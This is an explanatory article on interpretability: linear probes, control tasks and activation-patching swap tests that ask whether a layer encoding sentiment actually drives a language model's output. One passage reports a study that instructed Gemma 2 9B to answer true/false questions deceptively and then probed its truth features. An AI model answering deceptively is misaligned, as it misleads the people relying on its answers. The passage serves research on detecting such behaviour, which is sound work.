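# Linear probes and causal tests of sentiment in language models: does a layer that encodes sentiment determine the output?

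## What a sentiment probe reads from a language model

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal numbers to test whether they predict some property of the input. In a language model, a program that writes text by predicting one word after another, that property might be the part of speech of a word, the language of a passage, or the sentiment of a text, meaning whether it expresses a positive or negative opinion. Probes detect sentiment easily. In *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too*, Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) trained probes on three of Meta's Llama models. In the two larger models, a probe on a middle layer correctly classified about 95% of unseen film-review sentences.

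A score like that shows that the layer contains the information, but not whether the model uses it to choose its next word. Following one prompt through a model helps explain why.

### From a prompt to the next word

In *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2024) used prompts like "I thought this movie was great, I loved it. Conclusion: This movie is". They chose this form because even small models continue it sensibly, with a word like "great" after a favourable review and a word like "terrible" after a hostile one.

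Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network built from a stack of similar layers. A transformer starts by cutting the prompt into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. This prompt has sixteen tokens, one for each word and punctuation mark. The model then looks up a vector for each token, a list of numbers fixed during training. The list has 768 numbers in GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a model OpenAI released in 2019.

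The vectors then pass through the layers, twelve of them in GPT-2 small. Each position in the prompt keeps one running vector, and every layer adds something to it. Researchers call the running vector the residual stream, and "state" is short for its value at one layer and one token position. The picture goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write it as a sum, which for layer 10 comes to:

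state after layer 10 = state after layer 9 + attention output + MLP output

Attention moves information between positions. At "is", it computes a weight for each token up to and including "is", then adds a weighted sum of vectors from those positions to the state at "is". The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small network inside the layer) transforms the state at each position separately.

Models of this kind attend only to the current token and earlier ones, so the state at "great" cannot reflect "loved", which comes later. The same final "is" appears in both positive and negative reviews, so its initial vector contains no information about the reviewer's opinion. Any information about the film in later states at that token comes through attention.

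After the last layer, the model turns the state at the final position, h, into one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Each token has an output vector u, and its logit is, apart from a rescaling step, the dot product u·h, which is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors. The model then exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their sum to get the probability of each possible next token.

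For sentiment, only the balance between praise and criticism matters. Tigges and colleagues therefore pick n positive words and n negative words and compute the logit difference:

logit difference = average over the n pairs of (logit of positive word − logit of negative word)

The model is more likely to produce praise when the logit difference is above zero and criticism when it is below. With a single pair of words, a difference of 2 makes "great" about 7.4 times as likely as "terrible", since e² ≈ 7.4. The logit difference also registers shifts too small to change which word ranks first, which accuracy would miss.

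### The probe, its direction and the projection

Linear probes under that name date from Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). They worked on image classifiers and compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network, which take readings without affecting what they measure. For sentiment, the probe has this form:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

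Here h is the state at a chosen layer and position, w is a list of weights the same length as h, and b is a constant. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1, so p serves as the probe's estimated probability that the text is positive.

To train the probe, a researcher runs the model on texts with known labels, saves the states, and adjusts w and b until p is as close as possible to the labels. The model's own weights do not change. Fitting a linear classifier in the usual way is a convex problem, as Alain and Bengio note, so the fit cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally the best.

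A probe with 768 adjustable weights can memorise a few dozen examples, so only its score on held-out data is informative. Tigges and colleagues had 85 adjectives for their film prompts and set 30 aside for testing. They trained the probe on the model's states at the adjective and kept the verbs ("loved", "hated") out of training.

The layer-by-layer check used k-means, a clustering method closely related to the probe, which sorts states into two groups without seeing labels. In GPT-2 small, from layer 1 to layer 9, the groups matched the sentiment of every unseen adjective and every verb. The scores come in steps of one twelfth, so each test probably used only about a dozen words. Accuracy was lower on sentences in which an adverb carried the sentiment ("The traveller [adverb] walked to their destination"), ranging from 55% to 84% between layers 1 and 11. A figure like "95% accurate" therefore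 applies only to a particular layer, position and set of test texts.

Dividing w by its length gives the probe direction d, a vector of length one. The dot product d·h is the projection of the state on that direction, which measures how far the state lies along it. For example, suppose each state has two numbers, w = (3, 4) and b = −8. The length of w is 5, so d = (0.6, 0.8). A state h = (2, 1) has projection 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. The probe computes 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 − 8 = 2, and sigmoid(2) ≈ 0.88, so it classifies the state as positive. It does the same for any state with a projection above 1.6.

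The state (6, −2) is far from (2, 1), but its projection is also 2, so the probe gives both states the same probability. A real probe on GPT-2 small works the same way in 768 dimensions. It keeps one number per state and ignores every difference at right angles to d, even differences that the rest of the model may use.

The one number can still be informative, because by the later layers it reflects the word in its context. Tigges and colleagues tracked this number, the projection on the probe's direction, through GPT-2 small for the text "You never fail. Don't doubt it. I don't like you." In the first layers the projections at "fail" and "doubt" were negative, as expected from the words alone. A few layers later they had turned positive, while the projection at "like" had turned from positive to negative. In all 27 such cases of negation, the projection changed sign between the first and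 the tenth layer.

### Concepts as directions

A single direction that works this well fits the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models store concepts as directions in the space of their states. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguish at least three meanings of the hypothesis. The first concerns word pairs, where subtracting the vector for "king" from the vector for "queen" gives roughly the same direction as subtracting "man" from "woman". The second concerns measurement, and holds that a linear probe can read the value of a concept. The third concerns intervention, and holds that adding a suitable vector to the state changes one concept in the output without changing others.

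Park and colleagues prove that the three senses of linear representation are connected, but their proof concerns the model's final state h, which is multiplied directly with the output vectors u. The logit of "great" minus the logit of "terrible" equals h·(u_great − u_terrible), so this difference is a projection of the final state, up to a constant factor. At layer 10 of a deeper model, many later layers still transform the state, so no such identity holds, and a direction that measures sentiment well may be useless for intervention.

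Researchers partly understand why language models represent concepts as directions. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) proves, for a simplified mathematical model of text, that next-word training favours this arrangement when it uses gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network step by step. Real models follow it only in part. Barez and colleagues list many counterexamples and call the linear representation hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the name covers a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

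Some of the early evidence for the idea came from sentiment. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network, without sentiment labels, to predict the text of 82 million Amazon product reviews one byte (roughly one character) at a time. They then fitted a linear classifier to the network's 4,096 internal units and found one that strongly predicted sentiment, which became known as the sentiment neuron. A threshold on that unit alone classified IMDB film reviews with 92.30% accuracy, against 92.88% for all 4,096 units together.

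A single unit corresponds to a direction along a coordinate axis, so Tigges and colleagues count the single-unit result as a linear representation of sentiment. The axes of a transformer's residual stream have no special role, so there is no reason to expect sentiment to sit in one entry of the state. A probe can find it along a direction that combines all the entries.

Radford and colleagues also fixed the unit at +1 or −1 while the network generated text. It produced mostly praise at +1 and mostly complaints at −1. Some reviews generated at −1 still contained positive sentences, which they attributed to a training set with over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. The results are evidence that the unit influences the output, but they printed only samples and did not count how often the sentiment came out as intended. Their network was also a single-layer recurrent one,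 which processes text in sequence and carries all its information forward in one running memory. A transformer has many layers and positions, and sentiment can reach the output by routes that bypass any one layer or position.

### Encoded and used

The sentiment neuron passed two tests, which support different claims. Sentiment is encoded, or present, in a layer if a classifier can predict it from the layer's states on texts the classifier has not seen. The model uses sentiment if its output depends on the states that encode it.

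The claim that a layer encodes sentiment is weaker than the claim that it determines the output. The prompt already contains the sentiment, and Alain and Bengio stress that processing can never add information about the input. Layers differ in how easily a linear classifier can extract the sentiment. Barez and colleagues warn that a layer may hold leftovers from earlier processing that later layers never use. This matters a great deal to anyone who wants to explain or control what the model writes, but hardly at all for a filter that only has to flag hostile text, since the sentiment only needs to be present.

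Di Palma and colleagues compared probes on the state at the last token with the same models' answers when asked for the sentiment, using the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a standard set of film-review sentences. Their comparison gives some indication of how far the two might diverge.

| Model | Layers | Best last-token probe | At layer | Asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 93.5% | 8 | 72.1% |
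| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 95.2% | 13 | 77.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 95.3% | 14 | 93.4% |

The best probe was non-linear for the smallest model and linear for the other two. A non-linear probe on the smallest model reached 94.5% at layer 10, with states averaged over the whole sentence. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that linear probes for emotions stop improving at the same layer of that model.

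The figures do not show that the 1B model fails to use the sentiment encoded at layer 10. An answer to a direct question also depends on how well the model handles the question. When Di Palma and colleagues had the 3B model reason step by step before answering, its score rose from 77.6% to 91.5%. A model might answer such questions badly and still use the same sentiment when it continues a review. The 8B model answers about as accurately as its probe, but its answers might depend on states other than those the probe reads, or on other directions in the same states.

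Changing the layer itself would show whether the output depends on the sentiment encoded there. Suppose a probe at layer 10 is 95% accurate, and the model is halfway through the prompt about the great movie. We can reverse the sentiment at layer 10, for instance by replacing the state's projection on d with the projection from a hostile review, and then run the remaining layers as usual. If the output depends on this projection, the logit difference should fall, perhaps far enough for "terrible" to become more likely than "great". If nothing later in the model depends on it, the next word will be the same, however accurate the probe is.

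## How a layer can encode sentiment without using it

A sentiment probe's accuracy sometimes comes from the words of the review or from the probe itself, and a better probing experiment can reveal this. In other cases the layer does encode sentiment but the rest of the model doesn't use it, which no probing experiment can detect.

### Sentiment in the words themselves

"Wonderful" and "terrible" already have different vectors before the first layer runs. Leung (2026), in *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, trained linear probes on Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model with 26 layers, using 144 template sentences that each contained a positive or negative adjective. The probe on the initial word vectors, which Leung counts as layer 0, classified all 48 test sentences correctly. None of the test adjectives had appeared in the probe's training sentences, but the probe could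 still classify them because words with similar meanings, such as "glorious" and "wonderful", have similar vectors. Accuracy stayed at 100% through most of the model and fell to about 96–98% in the deepest layers.

A perfect probe score at layer 10 of such a model therefore does not show that the first ten layers processed sentiment. Leung repeated the experiment with a label that no single word determines. Some sentences negated the adjective, so "wonderful" and "not terrible" counted as positive, while "terrible" and "not wonderful" counted as negative.

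A linear probe that only adds up word vectors cannot classify both "wonderful" and "not terrible" as positive and both "terrible" and "not wonderful" as negative. Suppose "wonderful" alone scores g, "terrible" alone scores t, and adding "not" changes either score by n, where a score above zero means positive. Classifying the two positive phrases correctly requires g > 0 and t + n > 0, so g + t + n > 0. Classifying the two negative phrases correctly requires t < 0 and g + n < 0, so g + t + n < 0, which contradicts the first result.

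As expected, the probe scored at chance (50%) on the initial vectors. Its accuracy on 64 test sentences rose to 73% at layer 4, 88% at layer 5 and 100% at layer 8. The early layers of Gemma 3 1B evidently combine the negation with the adjective. This fits the sign changes that Tigges and colleagues saw under negation in GPT-2 small.

Comparing a layer with the initial vectors takes little work and shows whether the model had to compute the property, but not whether the model later uses it. Even the sentiment in the initial vectors might have a large effect on the output, since the reviewer's opinion enters the model there.

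### A probe that learns the labels by itself

Barez and colleagues recount that, between 2016 and 2019, researchers used probes to catalogue many kinds of information in network states. This raised the question of how much of the probes' accuracy was due to the probes themselves. If a state identifies the current word, a flexible probe can memorise which words are positive.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes on ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018, to label each word with one of 45 part-of-speech tags. They then gave every distinct word a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict those tags. Random tags follow no rule of grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorising words. They call this a control task, and define selectivity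 as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, weights limited to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP scored a tenth of a point higher than the linear probe on the real tags, but it was also far better at memorising the random ones. Even the linear probe scored 71.2% on the random tags. Shrinking the MLP to ten hidden units barely reduced its accuracy on the real tags and made it much more selective. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain such probes, did not reliably improve selectivity.

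Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. Probes on ELMo's second layer were slightly less accurate than probes on the first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on word identity, which is easier to extract close to the input. When they replaced ELMo's trained layers with an untrained network, the linear probe still reached 96.3% accuracy, but its selectivity was only 20.6.

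For sentiment, the equivalent control task would label each adjective positive or negative by coin toss, so that "superb" might count as negative in every sentence. A probe could memorise these labels only for adjectives in its training set, and should be right about half the time on unseen ones. Testing a sentiment probe on new vocabulary, as in the tests by Leung and by Tigges and colleagues, therefore already provides much of the check on memorisation that a control task would.

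Leung also retrained the probe on shuffled labels as a control and reported a selectivity of up to 0.73. With two equally common classes, selectivity should be about 0.5 at most. A value of 0.73 means the control probe classified no more than 27% of the test sentences correctly, well below chance. This is probably an accident of shuffling labels in a small experiment, and averaging over many shuffles would give a more stable baseline.

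*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) considers control tasks too trivial to resemble language, because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in the control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This gap, called selectivity, made it the least selective probe in the comparison, but another test in the same paper indicated the opposite. Selectivity is best taken as a rough guide to how much a probe can memorise.

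Many researchers now obtain a direction without fitting a classifier, by subtracting the average state of the negative texts from the average state of the positive ones. Memorisation is less of a worry with such a direction, especially if they test it on separate texts. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) still compares directions of this kind with two controls, one that randomises the labels and another that randomises the direction. The two controls' scores differ more in spread than in average, so the comparison accounts for each control's spread.

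### Properties that accompany sentiment

A probe can pass a control task and still detect something other than sentiment. Suppose most of the positive reviews in a training set are about family films and most of the negative ones are about horror films. A probe could then score well by detecting genre. It could also rely on length, punctuation or a chatty style if these correlate with sentiment. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, note that an accurate probe shows only that the state encodes something correlated with the property, and they doubt that probing can isolate what that something is.

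The usual remedy is to balance the data, with as many positive horror reviews as negative ones, or to train on one topic and test on another. This works for the correlates the researcher has thought of. It cannot separate sentiment from something that nearly always comes with it, such as whether the reviewer would recommend the film. Intervening on the direction does not separate them either, because the intervention changes whatever the direction encodes.

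### What no probe can detect

Comparing the layer with the initial vectors, running a control task and balancing the data can together show that the layer encodes sentiment the model computed, unless the probe is detecting a correlate that nobody has checked. These checks do not test whether the model uses the encoded sentiment, because a probe's result depends only on the labels and on the states at one layer.

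Two models could be identical up to layer 10 but differ in whether their later layers use the sentiment encoded there to output "great" or "terrible". Their states at layer 10 are the same, so every probe and every control gives the same result for both models. Telling them apart requires a test that involves the later layers. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) makes the related point that control tasks and untrained networks calibrate scores for a whole task or a whole network, but do not measure how much the state at one site affects the output.

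Ravichander and colleagues showed in 2020 that networks can encode properties that don't help with their task. They trained networks on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. One version of the training data contained only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, about 70,000 in all. Since tense never varied, it could not help the network choose an answer. They then froze the network and trained a probe to tell past from present tense on separate sentences.

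In a recurrent network that averages its states over the sentence, the tense probe scored 82.8% when tense had been useless for the training task and 82.9% when the training data had mixed tenses, against a chance level of 50%. The pattern was the same for singular and plural subjects and objects, with scores between 72% and 80% for properties that the task did not need. A comparable experiment for sentiment would train a network to tell favourable film reviews from favourable restaurant reviews, and then probe it for sentiment.

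Much of the information came from the word vectors, which other researchers had already trained on a different task. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, the tense probe's score on the averaging network fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. The scores were again almost the same whether or not the task needed tense.

In an artificial task, the property had no connection to the answer. The network had to judge whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, "a" or "b". The researchers inserted the letter "c" at a random place in half of the strings. A probe on the network's state still detected whether a string contained a "c" with accuracy well above chance. Smaller networks kept less of this information, which suggests that spare capacity is part of the reason networks keep it.

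The networks in these experiments were small, and each learned a single task. A modern language model learns to continue many kinds of text, so sentiment will help it predict some words but may be irrelevant to the next one. After "I loved this film, which was directed by", the next word is probably a name. The model's states may well encode the reviewer's enthusiasm, but that enthusiasm probably has little effect on which name the model produces.

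### Information left over from earlier layers

Later layers are likely to encode sentiment that the model has already used, because each layer only adds to the residual stream, and earlier information stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Once attention has copied the sentiment of "loved" to the final position, the state at "loved" may still encode it in all the remaining layers.

After the last layer, only the state at the final position affects the next word, so sentiment encoded at earlier positions has no effect. Leung's probes were still accurate on plain sentiment in the deepest layers, but they used states averaged over the positions of the sentence. By the end of the last layer, only one of those positions could still influence the next word.

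In the middle of a model, researchers have to measure how much a position influences the output. Tanyel and Ayvaz did this in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, using film reviews in which one adjective and one verb carried the sentiment. They replaced the entire state at one word with the state from a review of the opposite sentiment. They then expressed the resulting change in the output as a share of the total effect, the change from replacing the whole review. At layer 2, the adjective and the verb each accounted for about half of the total effect, but at layer 10 the verb accounted for about a tenth.

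In GPT-2 small, by comparison, the clusters that Tigges and colleagues computed still matched the sentiment of every verb at layer 9. Because the results come from different models, they only suggest that a verb's sentiment can remain readable after the state at that verb has lost most of its influence.

### Directions that later layers do not read

A state can also encode sentiment at a position that affects the output, but along a direction that the later layers do not respond to. Take the two-number state h = (2, 1) and the probe direction d = (0.6, 0.8) from the earlier example. Suppose everything after this layer depends only on the projection of h onto another direction, r = (0.8, −0.6), which is 0.8 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.

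Reversing the state's projection on d from 2 to −2 moves the state to (−0.4, −2.2) and changes the probe's classification from positive to negative. The projection on r is still 0.8 × (−0.4) − 0.6 × (−2.2) = 1, so the output does not change. Because d and r are at right angles, moving a state along one does not affect its projection on the other.

Something close to this seems to happen with moral framing in a pretrained model. In *Decoded but Unused* (2026), Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz took 100 morally difficult events from *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones* and wrote a sympathetic, a condemning and an abstract account of each. They gave these accounts to two versions of Google's Gemma 3 4B, one only pretrained and one also trained to follow instructions. They used the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No" as the model's verdict on whether the actions in each account were justified.

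A linear probe on the last token's state distinguished sympathetic from condemning accounts with 92% accuracy in the pretrained model and 97% in the instruction-tuned one. Switching from the condemning to the sympathetic account raised the difference between the verdicts "Yes" and "No" by an average of 12.18 in the instruction-tuned model, but by only 0.04 in the pretrained model (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.16).

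This is good evidence that the pretrained model does not use the framing for its verdict. The researchers changed the whole account, so the framing could have affected the output through any layer or position, but on average it made no difference. However, the result covers only "Yes" and "No" answers. A pretrained model has not been specially trained to answer questions, and the framing might well affect how it would continue the story.

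Konrad and colleagues compared two directions at each layer to see what instruction tuning had changed. The framing direction was the average state for sympathetic accounts minus the average state for condemning ones. The judgment direction was the output vector of "Yes" minus that of "No". In the pretrained model, the cosine of the angle between them stayed within about 0.05 of zero at all 34 layers, so the two were almost at right angles, as unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions usually are. In the instruction-tuned model, the cosine rose to 0.31 at layer 25, an angle of about 72°.

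Information in a middle layer can affect the output even when it lies at a right angle to the output vectors. In the same experiments, the cosine was still below 0.05 at layer 20 of the instruction-tuned model. The researchers found four directions that captured most of the difference between the accounts, made them exactly perpendicular to the judgment direction, and removed them from the states at that layer. This shrank the effect of the framing on the verdict by 82%, compared with at most 23% when they removed four random directions. Later layers must therefore have converted the information into a form that affects "Yes" and "No".

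*Decoded but Unused* also compares moral framing with ordinary sentiment, using only 30 pairs of positive and negative descriptions of food, music, places and weather. In the instruction-tuned model, the cosine between the sentiment direction and the judgment direction was 0.022 at layer 25 and peaked at 0.140 at layer 32. Sentiment and moral framing thus align with the "Yes" and "No" vectors at different depths. These cosines don't measure how much sentiment affects the answer.

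In other cases, a model uses the property but responds only weakly to the direction that decodes it. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) studied facts such as "Tokyo is part of Japan" in four models. They fitted a linear map from the state at "Tokyo" to a later state at "Japan", and used its inverse to find one direction for each parent concept, such as "Japan". Decoding succeeded if the state at "Tokyo" had its largest dot product with the direction for "Japan". To test whether these directions control the output, they subtracted the direction for "Japan" at every layer, added the one for another parent, such as "India", and checked whether "India" became more probable than "Japan" as the answer.

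| Domain | Llama 3.2 3B: decoding | Llama 3.2 3B: control | Qwen3 14B: decoding | Qwen3 14B: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 76% | 63% | 76% | 55% |
| Research topics | 69% | 14% | 58% | 12% |
| Persons | 92% | 69% | 85% | 25% |
| Organisations | 96% | 75% | 90% | 46% |
| Organisms | 90% | 65% | 80% | 12% |

In Alibaba's Qwen3 14B, the directions identified the right group for 80% of the organisms, but changing them altered the answer in only 12% of cases. The decoding was sound, because accuracy across the four models fell from 74–84% to below 2% when Sakata and colleagues shuffled the parent labels in the test set. Whether the answer changed also depended on the choice of direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, the fitted directions changed the answer in 56% of cases, while random directions of the same length did so in 0.14%.

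Something in Qwen3 14B's states must lead to the right answer, because the researchers tested only facts on which the model had answered a multiple-choice question correctly. The model may rely mainly on other directions, or on a non-linear combination of them, or the edit may have been too weak or too strong. A failed intervention along one direction is much weaker evidence about the property as a whole than about that direction.

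The texts used for fitting also matter. In Llama 3.1 8B, maps fitted on one domain, such as persons, often still decoded the right parents in another, such as organisms, but their control over the answer dropped sharply and, for some pairs of domains, almost vanished. If sentiment behaves the same way, a direction fitted on film reviews could classify hotel reviews quite well but have little effect on what the model writes about a hotel.

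## The swap test, step by step

The swap test changes one number partway through a model's run and checks whether the predicted next word changes. It needs two prompts of opposite sentiment. The researcher alters the model's run on one prompt, the base input, using a number taken from its run on the other, the source input. That number is the projection of the model's state in the source run onto the probe direction d.

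Tigges and colleagues call this directional activation patching. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) call the same calculation one-dimensional distributed interchange intervention in *CausalGym*, a benchmark of 29 grammatical tasks.

### The procedure

1. Write pairs of positive and negative prompts that differ only in sentiment and have the same number of tokens.
2. Run the model on all of them, and keep the pairs for which it gives the expected next word on both sides.
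3. Fit d on prompts whose sentiment words do not occur in the test pairs.
4. Choose a layer and a position, using only the training prompts.
5. Run the model on the base input and on the source input, and save the state at the chosen site from each run.
6. Run the base input again, but replace the state at that site with h′ = h_base + (d·(h_source − h_base)) d. Let the remaining layers run as usual.
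7. Compare the logit difference with that of the unaltered base run, and note whether its sign has changed.
8. Exchange base and source, and repeat.

In step 6, d·(h_source − h_base) is a single number, the difference between the two states along d. Because d has length one, adding that multiple of d to h_base gives the new state the same projection onto d as the source. The components at right angles to d keep their values from the base run.

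For example, the base might be the film-review prompt with "horrible" and "hated", and the source the same prompt with "incredible" and "enjoyed". If the state at the adjective has a projection of −3 in the base run and 2 in the source run, the swap adds 5d to the state at "horrible". The prompt still contains "horrible" and the rest of that state is unchanged, so if the model now continues with "great", its output depends on the projection.

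The new value is one that the model computed for a real text. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) see this as a safeguard, since an arbitrary value could push the state outside the range that the model normally produces. The safeguard is only partial, because the altered state combines one number from a favourable review with hundreds from a hostile one.

### Choosing the pairs

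The prompts should have equal length so that the two states come from corresponding words. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that CausalGym's released code mixed up the token positions of base and source. This error is harmless when both sentences have the same number of tokens up to the chosen site, but only ten of the 29 tasks met that condition. On the other 19, the code picked the wrong token in 12–100% of the training pairs, depending on the task.

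Tanyel and Ayvaz corrected the positions and re-ran those 19 tasks on five small models. They compared each swap with whole-state patching, which copies the entire state from the source run. For swaps along the mean-difference direction (the average positive state minus the average negative one), the typical effect rose from 58–78% of the whole-state effect to 96–98%.

Prompts built from templates are easy to make the same length. For real film-review phrases, Tigges and colleagues took 460 pairs from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, matching phrases with the same number of tokens. The words at each position may still not correspond, so "awful" in one phrase may line up with "the" in the other.

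They also dropped the 17% of phrases misclassified by the model, Pythia-1.4B, which belongs to a family of open models built for research. If a model already continues a hostile review with praise, a change of sign after the swap is hard to interpret. This limits the results to texts that the model handles well.

A report of a swap test should also state exactly where the swap was made. Tigges and colleagues write that they swapped at the adjective and the verb. But according to Tanyel and Ayvaz, the script that produces the published figures uses runs that swap at every position of the layer.

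### What to measure

Let z be the logit difference. The effect of the swap is the change in z from the base run to the altered run, and the total effect is the change in z from the base run to the source run. Dividing the swap's effect by the total effect gives a percentage. At 0%, the swap did not change z, and at 100%, it moved z to its value in the source run.

Suppose z is −2 for the base and +3 for the source, a gap of 5. A swap that brings z to −0.5 moves it 1.5, an effect of 30%, and z stays negative. A swap that brings z to +0.5 has an effect of 50% and counts as a flip. The flip rate, the share of pairs in which z changes sign, therefore depends on both where z starts in the base run and how far the swap moves it.

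The average effect and the flip rate can differ widely. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2023) used sentences that mention two people and end where the model should name one of them. Tanyel and Ayvaz cite a case from that work in which copying a whole state lowered the logit difference by 123.6% of its starting value, taking the average past zero, but only 54.8% of the predictions flipped. Makelov and colleagues prefer the logit-difference measure, and Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, value it because it registers partial effects. Reporting both makes sense because a few pairs with very large changes can dominate an average.

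Probabilities are a less convenient measure because equal changes in z can change them by very different amounts. Raising z from −6 to −3 raises the probability of "great" over "terrible" from 0.2% to 4.7%, while raising z from −1.5 to +1.5 raises it from 18% to 82%. The choice of measure can affect the conclusions. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) patched GPT-2 XL as it recalled facts, and the last token of the subject looked considerably more important by probability than by logit difference.

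The outcome measured also has to be the model's next word. A probe on the altered state would always indicate success, because the swap gives that state the source's projection on d. A probe on a later layer is only slightly better, because the edit tends to persist in the residual stream and the probe may detect it even if the next word doesn't depend on it. *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2* (2025) replaced GPT-2's internal values one layer at a time, using sentences of opposite sentiment, but scored the outcome with a linear probe on the final layer. That measures whether the final layer encodes the new sentiment, which might happen without changing the next word.

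Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured both outcomes in Gemma 2 9B after instructing it to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a state into many learned features, and removed some of those features from the state at layer 20. Removing features that aligned with a truth probe, but did not especially affect the output, shifted the probe's reading by 24% and flipped 6% of the answers. Removing an equally large set that ranked high on both probe alignment and output sensitivity shifted the reading by only 5% but flipped at least 13% of the answers. Using the probe to rank these two edits by their effect on the answers would therefore have put them in the wrong order. Removing random features flipped 1% of the answers.

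The same experiment shows why it helps to run every pair in both directions. On 800 statements, removing the features that ranked high on both counts changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" but only 4 from "False" to "True". Tiwari and colleagues expected this, since removing evidence for "True" can only push answers toward "False". A swap along a direction that represents sentiment should turn praise into criticism and vice versa. A swap that works only one way may just be making one set of words more likely, whatever the review says.

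### The two factors behind the effect

A short calculation shows why some directions work better than others. Keep the rest of the base run as it is, and treat z as a function of the state at the chosen site. Let w be the gradient of this function, a list of slopes that give the rate at which z rises with each entry of the state. (From here on, w always means this gradient and not the probe's weights.)

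Adding a small vector v to the state changes z by about w·v. Let Δ be the change of state from base to source, h_source − h_base. The swap adds v = (d·Δ)d, so

effect of the swap ≈ w·((d·Δ)d) = (w·d)(d·Δ)

The factor d·Δ is how much the two states differ along d, and w·d is how strongly the output responds to movement along d. In this approximation, the swap has no effect if either factor is zero.

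Copying the whole state adds all of Δ, which changes z by about w·Δ. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, in the same approximation, the effects of swapping along each of a full set of perpendicular directions add up to w·Δ. Each direction therefore contributes part of the whole-state effect, although some contributions can be negative.

The approximation is inexact because the slopes change as the state moves. Tanyel and Ayvaz reduce the error by taking the gradient halfway between the base and source states. With this change, the estimate w·Δ at the final position after the last layer was typically within 4% of the true effect in each of thirteen models.

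The formula is less accurate earlier in the network, because a swap there can also change how much weight later attention gives to the altered position. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that swapping along it produces a desired change in the output. At 4,894 of 18,221 sites, at least one trained direction moved the output further than the formula's maximum.

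Researchers usually average over many pairs, and the average of a product generally differs from the product of the averages. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) gives an exact formula for the gap between the change a probe implies and the change an intervention causes. One term is the covariance between the edit and the model's sensitivity. If the output is least sensitive for the pairs that differ most along d, the average effect will be smaller than the product of the average edit and the average sensitivity.

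Fitting a probe does not use w. It favours directions along which the classes are far apart relative to the spread within each class, so a probe direction d can have a large d·Δ and almost any value of w·d.

### An example with three numbers

Suppose that a state consists of three numbers. A typical hostile review has the state (−4, −1, 0) and a typical favourable one has (4, 1, 0). The rest of the model computes

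z = 3h₂ + h₃

where h₂ and h₃ are the second and third numbers. The output is therefore −3 for the hostile review and +3 for the favourable one, with w = (0, 3, 1) and Δ = (8, 2, 0). The table shows what happens when the hostile review is the base.

| Swap along | w·d | d·Δ | Change in z | z after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate 1 | 0 | 8 | 0 | −3 |
| Coordinate 2 | 3 | 2 | 6 | +3 |
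| Coordinate 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Mean difference, (4, 1, 0)/√17 | 0.73 | 8.25 | 6 | +3 |
| Ideal probe, (32, 2, 0)/√1028 | 0.19 | 8.11 | 1.52 | −1.48 |
| Whole state | – | – | 6 | +3 |

Swapping coordinate 2 flips the output because it is the only coordinate that both differs between the reviews and affects z. The reviews differ most on coordinate 1, but z does not depend on it. Coordinate 3 affects z but is 0 in both reviews.

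The mean-difference direction points straight from one state to the other, so swapping along it copies the entire change and has the full effect. But it lies at an angle of 76° to the axis of coordinate 2, so a full effect doesn't prove that d is the direction the output depends on.

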